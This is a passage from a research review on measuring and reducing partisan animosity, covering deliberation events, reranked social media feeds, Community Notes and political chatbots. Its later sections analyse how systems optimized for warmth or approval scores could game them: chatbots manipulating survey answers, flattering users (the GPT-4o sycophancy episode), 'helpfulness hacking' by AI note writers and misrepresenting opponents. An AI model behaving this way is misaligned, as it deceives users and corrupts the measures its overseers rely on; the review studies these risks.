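| Comfort with having friends among them | +0.50 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Willingness to discuss politics with them | +1.19 | +0.53 |

Sympathy and willingness to talk rose equally at first, but only willingness was still clearly higher at the follow-up. Perhaps people forgot how likable their partner was but remembered that arguing with a Conservative had been less unpleasant than they expected.

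The later figures are less certain than the immediate ones. The control group had its own chats after answering the first survey, so it could no longer serve as an untreated comparison. De Jong therefore compared the treated group's later answers with the control group's answers from two or three weeks earlier. A political scandal in between would have affected only the treated group's answers.

### A weekend in Dallas

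A much more intensive treatment might have longer-lasting effects. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 policy proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions but didn't attend.

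Participants became much warmer toward the other party. Among those with the strongest policy views, Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29 and Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 8 to 24, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). This group had more room to warm than most because its ratings started so low.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020. By then, the warmer feelings and many policy views had largely reverted. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), participants' average position on immigration had moved from 4.34 to 3.17 during the weekend, but by July it was back to 4.01. Across all five issue areas, the small shift that remained seemed to disappear when compared with the control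 group.

The increase in political engagement did last. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. A year after the event, 91% of participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group. This is a benefit, but it isn't depolarization, since people can follow politics and vote because they despise the other side.

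The comparison is also limited because participants differed from the control group from the start. They had to be willing to give up a long weekend, and they were better educated and somewhat more liberal. This could explain part of the later differences, although Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics in their main analyses of voting. Dropout is a less likely explanation, since 463 of the 523 participants answered the survey a year later and the differences in background between the two groups had barely changed.

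The football league in Iraq provides better evidence of lasting change. Six months after it ended, Christians who had played with Muslims were still much more likely to train with Muslims every week. The league had given them new teammates and a new routine, whereas the participants in Dallas went home to their usual friends and news.

### Why warmth fades

Warmth toward the other party may fade because hostile news and conversations gradually undo a real change in attitude. Or people's attitudes may never have changed, and they only answered differently while the treatment was fresh in their memory.

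Santoro and Broockman expected the effects of conversations to wear off partly because people return to the social settings that polarized them. Fishkin and his co-authors also blame the return to familiar networks and media, along with an unusually bitter campaign. The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk favours the other explanation, arguing in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025) that treatments probably just bring certain considerations to mind for a while. He cites research showing that people's attitudes tend to stay close to a personal baseline, but this fits both explanations, because a person whose friends and news sources stay the same may keep returning to the same attitude.

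A bitter campaign can explain the fading only if it lowers treated participants' ratings of the other party more than the control group's. Suppose treated participants rate the other party at 40 and the control group rates it at 30. If the campaign lowers everyone's rating by 5 points, the ratings fall to 35 and 25, and the effect is still 10 points. Treated participants' ratings could fall further than the control group's if daily life pulls people back toward their usual level of hostility, but researchers would need to test this.

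To test whether daily life wears the new attitude down, researchers could pay a random half of both the treated group and the control group to avoid political news and social media for two weeks after the treatment. If it does, the treatment's effect should last longer among people who stay away from politics. If the effect fades just as quickly, it probably depended on the treatment being fresh in people's minds. The control group needs the same break because avoiding politics might make people warmer even without the treatment.

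Knowing exactly when the effect fades would also help. If it disappears within an hour, before people have seen any political news, the news can't have caused the decline. An effect that holds for several days and then shrinks is more likely to have been a real change. Researchers could also remind a random half of the participants of their conversation just before a later survey. If one sentence about the stranger they talked to restores most of the 9 degrees, the rating depends heavily on whom people have in mind.

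Finally, researchers could look for changes in behavior during the first few days after the treatment, such as whether people help a stranger from the other party when nobody mentions the study. A better daily environment might preserve a change in attitudes that daily life would otherwise reverse, but if only people's answers change, repeating the treatment will keep the score high without changing their attitudes.

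### Making an effect look durable

The simplest way to make an effect look durable is to measure it early. For example, if a treatment raises warmth by 10 points and loses three-quarters of its effect each week, the gain will be 2.5 points after one week but only about 0.6 after two. A team that sets its own follow-up date can decide which of these figures to report.

The Niskanen Center introduced *How to reduce partisan animosity*, an interview about the megastudy of 25 treatments, by writing that the effects "lasted". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the meta-analysis, because a large study can detect an effect even after most of it has faded. The share of the effect that remains is more informative than whether it is still statistically significant.

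An effect can also appear to last because the people it didn't persuade stop answering surveys, just as a platform can seem to reduce hostility by driving away its angriest users. A control group doesn't correct for this if the treatment annoyed people who felt colder toward the other party and made them less likely to answer the follow-up.

Real studies could have a similar problem. In Santoro and Broockman's experiment, people who knew their partner's party were slightly more likely to return after three months (p = 0.048), although there was no lasting gain that this difference could explain. Researchers can check for the problem by comparing the groups' return rates and how warm the returning participants were before the treatment.

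People may also repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. Someone who rated Republicans at 45 just after a video may put 45 again two weeks later, even though he would otherwise have put 35. To check, researchers could survey a random half of each group only at the follow-up. If the effect persists only among people who also answered the first survey, they may be repeating their earlier answers.

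### Effects that depend on continued exposure

A system can also keep its score high by never stopping the intervention. If a chatbot sends users a friendly story about the other party every morning, a survey on day 30 may show the effect of that morning's story. Similarly, the experiment by Stray and his colleagues reranked posts in users' feeds for six months. A difference in the final month shows that reranking has an effect while it continues, but doesn't show that the effect would last after the reranking stops.

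Researchers could separate the effect a chatbot has while it runs from the effect that lasts afterwards by turning it off for some users. Suppose they randomly assign users to have the chatbot for 0, 30 or 60 days. On day 60, the users who still have it are 5 points warmer than those who never had it, and the users who lost it on day 30 are 1 point warmer. The chatbot's effect is then 5 points while it runs and 1 point a month after it stops.

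An effect that requires continued exposure can still be worth having, as with blood pressure drugs, which work only while people take them. Many people use the same feed for years, so a feed that makes its users treat opponents better only while they use it could do so for a long time. But the benefit depends on the company, which could change the ranking at any time.

The football players in Iraq also kept meeting Muslims, but they did so by choice after the researchers' league had ended. A programme that leads people to form friendships or join a mixed club can therefore keep having an effect after it ends.

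### Rewarding the score at 30 days

The timing of a team's warmth measurements affects what its system learns to do. The table shows four imaginary candidates and the gains, in thermometer points, that surveys would record. Once exposure ends, the video and the chatbot's messages lose 75% of their effect each week, while the conversation loses 10%.

| Candidate | Straight after | On day 30 | 30 days after exposure ends |
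|---|---|---|---|
| Funny video, shown once | 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Conversation, held once | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot that sends a message every day | 6 | 6 | 0.0 |
| Message that drives unconvinced people out of the later survey | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An optimizer rewarded for immediate warmth would pick the video. If the team moved the survey to day 30, the optimizer would pick the chatbot, which would still be sending messages. The conversation would win only if the survey came 30 days after exposure ended. Even then, if the chatbot's last message led a few more unconvinced people to skip the survey, its false gain could rise to 3 points and the chatbot would win. Real effects tend to shrink over time, but a false gain from missing answers need not.

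Waiting to measure effects can even lead to worse choices. Suppose that messages' true immediate effects have a mean of zero and an SD of 2 points, and that every message loses three-quarters of its effect in a week. Suppose also that each survey's error has an SD of 2 points, and that effects and errors are independent and normally distributed. If a team picks the best of 1,000 messages by their immediate scores, the winner's expected true effect a week later is about 1.1 points. If it picks by scores measured a week later, that figure is only about 0.4, because the true differences between messages have shrunk while the errors haven't.

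A later survey is therefore useful only if some treatments fade more slowly than others, which is probably true. Santoro and Broockman cite studies in which brief conversations with trained canvassers had effects that lasted at least three months, and they note that some of those conversations included elements designed to make the effects last.

Later surveys also require many more people. On a scale with an SD of 20, researchers need about 215 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-point effect. Once three-quarters of that effect has faded, they need about 3,450 per group. Researchers in a 2026 chatbot experiment followed participants for a month, but a company comparing thousands of messages could hardly do that for each one. It would be tempted to predict the later scores from the immediate ones, which would make the immediate scores the target again.

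A compromise would be to use immediate scores to narrow thousands of candidates to a few dozen, then choose among those by their effects a month after exposure ends. The first cut would have to be lenient, because a strict one could eliminate a conversation that gains only 4 points at first but has a lasting effect.

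## What happened when social media feeds were reranked to reduce polarization?

A social media platform chooses posts whenever someone opens its app, so it can't wait a month to measure whether each one made Democrats warmer toward Republicans. It needs a score that software can calculate quickly from the post or from people's reactions to it. Bridging-based ranking moves posts up the feed if they score as likely to appeal to both sides of a divide or improve relations between them. Some researchers have instead moved hostile posts down.

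Reranking by these scores works as intended only if the scores pick out posts with the right quality, such as respect for opponents, and seeing more of those posts changes how people feel. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.8 with how respectful a post really is, and respectfulness has a correlation of 0.3 with the post's effect on attitudes. If the errors in these two relationships are unrelated, the score's correlation with the effect is only 0.24. The highest-scoring of 50 posts would be about 2.25 SD above average on the score, but its expected effect would be only about 0.54 SD above average.

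### How to score a post

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built a tool called Perspective to detect toxic comments and later added attributes such as curiosity and compassion. Stray and colleagues used it in two of the five algorithms they tested. One ranked posts by the average of six "bridging" attributes: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other also subtracted points for toxicity and for manipulative persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping:

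score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a man writes movingly about an assault on his daughter and blames all immigrants for it. His post might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, for a total of 0. A dull notice about a town meeting might score 0.2 for bridging and 0 for the other two, for a total of 0.2. The bridging average alone would rank his post first, while the full formula would rank the notice first.

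A classifier can do well in testing and still measure the wrong thing. Perspective's "nuance" attribute scored 0.88 on test data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Stray and colleagues found that it mostly picked out long comments, so they dropped it. If they had kept it, people could have moved their comments up the feed by padding them.

Another of the five algorithms scored posts by their predicted cross-party approval. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The lower of the two estimates became the post's score, and a post needed a score of at least 3 to qualify. The team didn't systematically check these estimates against the opinions of actual Democrats and Republicans.

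In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify hostile political posts. The model checked each post for the eight outcomes from the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, which include partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The model agreed well with human judges, but the cutoff is easy to exploit because an author who knows about it can avoid the hostile label by expressing only three.

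Community Notes, a feature of X, uses ratings by real people. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain that the software predicts each rating with this formula:

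predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ, which the software infers from past ratings, and the note's slant is fₙ. The note's own score, iₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint. A note generally appears only if iₙ exceeds 0.4.

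For example, suppose 1,000 raters on the left have a viewpoint of −0.5 and 50 raters on the right have a viewpoint of 0.5. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right find a note helpful, 86% of all raters approve of it. But the software in effect draws a line between the two groups' average ratings and takes the value at the midpoint, which is 0.5. If raters' general tendency and generosity account for 0.2 of that, the note scores 0.3 and stays hidden. A note that 80% of each group finds helpful has less support overall but scores 0.6. This simplified calculation shows why a large majority on one side isn't enough.

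The peacebuilding organization Build Up has proposed measuring a "polarization footprint" for whole platforms. This measure might help the public hold a company to account, but software would still need a score for each post to rank a feed.

### Ten days on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some political posts there. A browser extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then changed the treated groups' feeds for seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day.

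On the day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, while people who had seen more rated them 2.5 points colder than theirs did. Each result was barely statistically significant, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which makes both results more credible. Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, since 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

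Some of the change may have been temporary. When asked in the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts were 3.2 points warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, compared with 2.1 points the day after the experiment, though chance could explain the gap between the two results. They were also less angry and sad than the control group while scrolling, but not in the later survey. Insults people had just seen in the feed may have affected whom they pictured when they answered.

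The effect may also have come partly from people seeing less politics. Political posts made up about 32% of what people saw before the experiment, and a third of those were hostile. If the posts that filled the gaps had the same mix as the rest of the feed, hiding 91% of the hostile ones would have reduced politics to about 25% of the feed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by hiding the same number of ordinary political posts from another group.

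### Five algorithms on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested five ranking algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a longer and larger experiment that ran during and after the 2024 presidential election. Judges chose three of the algorithms from a competition, and the researchers added the two that used Perspective. A browser extension randomly assigned 9,386 people to either one of the five algorithms or their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X.

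The table shows the effects on two outcomes. The polarization index combined the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The experience index covered whether people had recently learned something useful or made a meaningful connection on each platform, and whether they had seen anything that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An asterisk marks results with p < 0.05.

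| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with high bridging scores | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down toxic and manipulative ones | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
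| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 points from a typical value of about 40 (p ≈ 0.06). Stray and colleagues put the long-term growth in affective polarization at 0.6 points a year, so the drop would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

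In the estimates, people also felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The two changes were about the same size, but neither was statistically significant on its own. If the estimates are right, about half of the fall in the index came from people liking their own side less. Any score based on the gap between feelings toward the two parties has this weakness.

This also complicates the comparison with the experiment on X. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 points are for warmth toward the other party alone. The comparable figure for Stray and colleagues' larger experiment may be closer to 0.7 points. Its participants also had less exposure, actively using the three sites on a computer for only about eight and a half minutes a day, while participants on X had their feed open for an average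 of 44 minutes a day.

### Did better scores produce better attitudes?

Raising bridging scores alone had no significant effect on polarization, but raising them while also penalizing toxicity and manipulation did. The two estimates were close enough that chance could explain the difference, so the results only tentatively suggest that removing hostile posts matters more than adding kind ones.

Add News had the largest estimated effect and didn't use a bridging score. It selected posts by the reliability and political balance of their sources and by their similarity to what each user had already seen. The researchers had intended it to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it didn't. A team that compared the five algorithms only by the bridging scores of the posts they showed could easily have rejected it.

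Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, although it was the closest to the idea behind Community Notes. The language model may have poorly predicted what Republicans and Democrats would value. Or its predictions may have been accurate, but reading posts that both sides like doesn't make people feel warmer toward opponents. Having several hundred partisans rate a sample of the chosen posts would show whether the predictions were accurate.

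The Challenging Stereotypes algorithm has the same problem at the second step. A post about Texas producing more solar energy than California defies a stereotype, but a Democrat can read it without changing their view of Republicans in Texas. Its designers hoped to correct false beliefs about opponents, but participants' beliefs about the other party's support for violence did not change significantly.

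Across all five algorithms, Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, knowledge of the news or well-being. The estimate for support for political violence was precise enough to make a reduction of more than about 0.02 SD unlikely. Short surveys placed in people's feeds also showed no effects, but few people answered, so the surveys could have missed a change of this size.

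Stray and colleagues report that general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But the survey scale ran from 0 ("Most people can be trusted") to 100 ("You can't be too careful"), so a higher raw answer meant less trust. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. The researchers probably did, since they call the result an increase in trust, but this needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

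### How reliable is such a small effect?

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan for the experiment, listed ten primary outcomes. If reranking affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Neither the plan nor the paper mentions a correction for testing multiple outcomes.

A simple correction for ten tests would require p < 0.005. The fall in polarization (p ≈ 0.02) would not meet that threshold, but the decline in user experience (p ≈ 0.002) would. The evidence that reranking made social media slightly less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people less polarized.

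This correction may be too strict for polarization, because reducing it was the main purpose of four of the five algorithms. The estimates for all five also pointed in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results because the algorithms shared a control group. Unusually polarized answers from that group would have made all five algorithms seem to reduce polarization.

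Only 53% of participants answered at least one of the two surveys that followed the start of reranking, and about 40% answered the last one. The plan had allowed for up to 80% nonresponse. About 7,700 people removed the extension within a week of installing it, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because reranking didn't start until at least two weeks after they signed up.

Stray and colleagues found that people with reranked feeds were about as likely to answer the later surveys as the control group, but a slight difference in who answered could still produce an effect as small as 0.027 SD. Suppose reranking changed nobody's attitudes but annoyed 3 of every 100 people who would otherwise have answered, so they didn't. If those 3 had, for other reasons, become 0.9 SD more polarized than the average participant, reranking would appear to have made the other 97 less polarized by 0.028 SD.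 The response rate would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, which the researchers' check could easily have missed.

### Would the effect last?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the effects of changing an algorithm as "permanent, and potentially compounding", because a platform can leave a new algorithm running, whereas a video or conversation ends. A steady reduction of 1.5 points would soon outweigh the short-lived average 5.4-point reduction from one-off treatments.

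But the experiment doesn't show whether the effect grew, held or shrank over time. The main estimate combines a survey from the week before the November election with one from January, and the researchers didn't report separate effects for the two. At the time of the earlier survey, three of the five algorithms had been changing Facebook feeds for about two weeks or less. The researchers also didn't survey participants after the reranking stopped.

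Stray and colleagues think the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone. The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing material, which would improve their friends' feeds. If constructive posts reached more people, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more of them.

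A larger dose may well help, but even a change made by the platform itself can fail. During the 2020 election, researchers worked with Meta to test several changes to Facebook and Instagram, such as chronological feeds and fewer posts from like-minded sources. None reduced polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks this is because those experiments didn't select for bridging content. That is plausible, but the success of Add News shows that bridging scores aren't the only possible explanation for a reduction.

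A platform would also have to accept the effects on its business. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Total time on the three sites, the originally planned measure, fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, or 2%, which could be due to chance. The commercial cost might therefore be small, although people who find their feeds less pleasant could leave after the few months the experiment covered.

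### Writing for the score

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge couldn't test the hope that creators will adapt to a better algorithm, or the risk that they will learn to write for its score. It changed the feeds of a few thousand people, so politicians and influencers had almost nothing to gain by changing their posts. Its results show how the scores worked on posts whose authors weren't trying to raise them.

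It would be easy to raise some scores without making a post less hostile. Suppose a campaign adds a sympathetic anecdote to a post attacking its opponents, and this raises the post's scores for personal story and compassion from 0.1 to 0.9. The post's average over the six bridging attributes rises by 0.27, even though the accusation stays the same. Penalties for insults and stereotypes would make this harder, but a skilled writer can drop the insults and still leave readers thinking the other party is evil.

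Community Notes provides the best evidence on how people respond to a bridging score, although it is meant to correct misleading posts, not to reduce hostility. The score depends on raters, who may have their own agendas. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites evidence that contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. It also notes that researchers have no formal account of what bridging-based ranking guarantees, which makes manipulation hard to anticipate.

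Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When 5% to 20% of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes, they could stop the algorithm from showing the notes they targeted. Even when all the raters were honest, over 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people rate. A feed that requires approval from both sides might have the same weakness, since a group that wanted the conflict to continue could mark down its opponents' most conciliatory posts to keep them hidden.

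Raters could also promote bad notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed in simulations on past data that coordinated accounts could fake cross-camp agreement for up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes. The simulations don't measure how often anyone has done this. X has added a safeguard against it.

Writers have already begun to optimize for the score. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that drafts several notes for a post and selects the ones most likely to earn a helpful rating. X's Community Notes team trained one of the system's models on data about what people had found helpful. The system also deletes its notes if they seem likely to fail based on early ratings. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone.

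An AI writer may earn good ratings without gaming them, by finding better sources and explaining them clearly, and the system separately checks whether sources support notes about images and videos. But Miller and colleagues judged the system's success by ratings and by how many notes appeared, and didn't have independent experts check the notes for accuracy. They cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is good evidence that notes were accurate before AI writers joined in 2025, but it doesn't show that notes optimized for ratings are equally accurate.

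Some of the same people had warned about this problem a year earlier. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems trained to maximize helpfulness scores could learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that persuade raters without being accurate. They also feared that AI writers would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. A depolarizing feed could become bland too if creators found that saying almost nothing was the safest way to please both parties.

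The evidence on blandness is mixed. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of an AI system's notes earned a helpful rating from the community, compared with 18% of human notes, but fewer of the AI's notes were rated unhelpful. Cautious, inoffensive writing would be expected to produce this pattern, but the AI's notes also arrived later and received fewer ratings, which makes either verdict less likely.

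Another feature of X lets volunteers suggest changes to AI-drafted notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that scores improved most when the AI adopted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. If raters cared only about tone, such challenges should have mattered less than edits to style. The finding rests on only 285 revisions, but it suggests that writers can raise this score by fixing real mistakes.

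Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building customizable feeds for Bluesky, a social network where users can choose their own ranking algorithms. Creators will have little reason to write for these feeds while few people use them. If the feeds become popular, researchers could follow the same creators over time and ask people from both parties whether the posts have become more respectful or only score better.

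## What could a conversational AI learn to do if rewarded on these measures?

A chatbot's developers can train it directly on a measure of depolarization over thousands of conversations, whereas a campaign that wants its posts to rank higher has to guess what the algorithm rewards. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that trained a chatbot, or automatically refined messages, to lower partisan animosity. Researchers have instead given chatbots written instructions and measured the effect. In *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), GPT-4o received a list of arguments for moderate views on a divisive policy issue. A six-minute chat with it reduced ideological polarization, and some of the effect remained a month later.

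*PACIFIER* (2026) uses trial-and-error training to lower a polarization score, but in a simulated network of opinions with no human respondents. The best available evidence therefore comes from depolarizing chatbots not trained on a score and from chatbots trained for other goals.

### From a conversation to a reward

Developers usually do such training by having the model write responses to a prompt, rating those responses with one or more reward signals, and updating the model to make highly rated responses more likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

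Developers training a chatbot on warmth would start with conversations. Suppose a Democrat who rates his warmth toward Republicans at 20 talks for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican. His score afterward could be misleading, because he may come to like the chatbot and still feel the same about actual Republicans.

He then rates Republicans again and answers 32, so the conversation earns a reward of 12. A chatbot has more ways to influence this answer than a video does. For example, it could ask him near the end whether he considers himself fair-minded. If he says yes, he may feel awkward about answering 20 again a minute later.

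A single rating gives developers little information about a whole conversation. If changes in ratings have an SD of 12 points, developers would need about 2,300 conversations in each of two styles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between them. So they would probably train a reward model to predict the change from a transcript, much as the Habermas Machine predicts approval. But a reward model can give high scores to signs of warming that don't cause it. If friendly people write longer messages and also warm more toward Republicans, the model may reward the chatbot for drawing out long messages, even though writing them doesn't improve anyone's view of Republicans.

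Finally, the developers update the chatbot toward replies with high predicted rewards and repeat the process. Each round makes the chatbot's conversations less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the predictions become less reliable. New surveys can correct this, but they only make the reward model better at predicting survey answers.

### What worked and what people enjoyed

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of a chatbot on 1,983 Americans. Each participant chose a political issue and wrote down their position on it. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, then played a supporter of either the participant's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position. The table compares the other three versions with the one that shared both the participant's party and their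 opinion.

| Chatbot | Thermometer gap (points) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Willingness to have more such discussions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Kim and colleagues predicted that conversations would reduce polarization most when they broke the expected link between party and opinion, and the results support this. The opponent who disagreed also seemed to help, but that effect disappeared among participants who correctly identified the chatbot's position. The effect may have come from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil.

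Compared with people who talked to a like-minded chatbot, those whose chatbot played an agreeing member of the other party felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party. When the chatbot played a disagreeing member of their own party, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed relative to the same comparison group, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from cooler feelings toward their own side. No group went without a conversation, so some of these differences could come from the like-minded chatbot making people more polarized.

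At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a survey presented as an unrelated study. The differences in warmth had disappeared. The one lasting effect was that people who had talked with a disagreeing member of their own party still saw themselves as about 4 points further from that party on the issue.

A system rewarded only for satisfaction would pick the like-minded chatbot, which reduced polarization least. Rewarding both satisfaction and reduced polarization would help, but it would also favour one kind of conversation. If developers count each point of satisfaction as 5 thermometer points, both disagreeing chatbots score worse than the like-minded one, while the agreeing opponent scores 3.9 points better. The agreeing opponent scores below the like-minded one only if a point of satisfaction counts for more than about 19 thermometer points.

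The combined reward would thus favour a chatbot that plays a Republican who shares each Democrat's opinions. In the experiment, talking to an opponent who agreed with them also shrank the gap people saw between the parties' positions by 9.6 points out of 100. That is an improvement only if they had exaggerated the gap, and agreement from an invented Republican is not evidence that they had. Participants found the chatbots that broke expectations less representative of their parties.

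### Training on approval

Training on users' approval has already gone wrong in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

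The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and its usual tests missed the problem. Internal evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway.

None of this concerned partisan hostility, but the risk could arise there too. A Democrat who complains about Republicans may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that joins in. If a company adds a reward for warmth toward Republicans, the chatbot will do best with replies that satisfy both rewards. It might tell the user that they are right about everything and that most Republicans secretly agree.

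A model can also learn to flatter users while appearing balanced. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined models trained on simulated users who preferred answers that matched their ideology. On political questions, answers that contrasted two sides tended to earn higher rewards. Many of these answers mentioned the opposing belief first, then explained why the user's belief was the right one. A program that checked only whether a chatbot mentioned both sides would pass them.

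Political slant can be just as subtle in a chatbot that nobody designed to be partisan. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of their earlier chats switched on and off, just before the midterm elections. With memory on, its answers leaned 0.10 SD further toward the user's party. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and the slant seemed to come from what its answers emphasized. These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but training that rewards agreement could increase the slant without adding any obvious flattery.

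### A Republican who is too green

A chatbot that plays a political opponent can be useful even if its portrayal is inaccurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 500 Democrats and Republicans each talk with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08 on a 5-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, compared with 3.73 for actual Republicans. Democrats had guessed that Republicans would score even lower than the chatbot did, so talking with it brought their beliefs closer to the truth even though it understated Republicans' support.

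This chatbot worked from brief instructions, with no training on warmth. People whose beliefs became more accurate also warmed more, so a reward for warmth might at first push the chatbot from 3.08 toward 3.73. But if Democrats liked an even greener Republican more, the reward would push the chatbot past 3.73, and it would start to mislead them in the other direction.

In an analysis of the conversations, the chatbots that played opponents differed from one that discussed cats and dogs mainly in how much they contradicted partisan stereotypes. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. The researchers didn't vary this content separately, so they can't be sure that contradicting stereotypes caused the warming. But if it did, a chatbot could earn more reward by contradicting stereotypes, even accurate ones.

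The untrained chatbots also changed what people chose to do, not just their ratings. In another of the experiments, people chose between spending three minutes talking with a real opponent and three minutes thinking about their own death, and then had to do what they had chosen. After chatting with a simulated opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% in the control group. A chatbot that presented opponents as more agreeable than they are might raise this figure further, but it would leave people unprepared for the real opponent they then met.

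### Changing minds instead

A chatbot could also make people warmer toward their political opponents by changing their opinions, which isn't what Stray and others mean by depolarization. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans either argue with a chatbot about a political issue or write an essay alone. Some argued for their own view and others against it.

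People who defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it became less hostile toward those who disagreed with them, by 0.21 SD more than people who argued against their own view with the chatbot. They also moved further toward the other side on the issue. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this shift could explain 15% of the difference in hostility, so persuasion was at most a small part of the effect.

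A reward for immediate warmth would therefore favour having people defend their own view. But support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 SD among people who did this, compared with people who wrote an essay for their own side (p = 0.024). This is weak evidence, because only 58 people wrote essays and 44% of answers about democratic norms started at the top of the scale, where they could fall but not rise. The reward could also miss slower benefits. In an exploratory result, people who argued against their own view with the chatbot reported more effort to see others' perspectives two weeks later.

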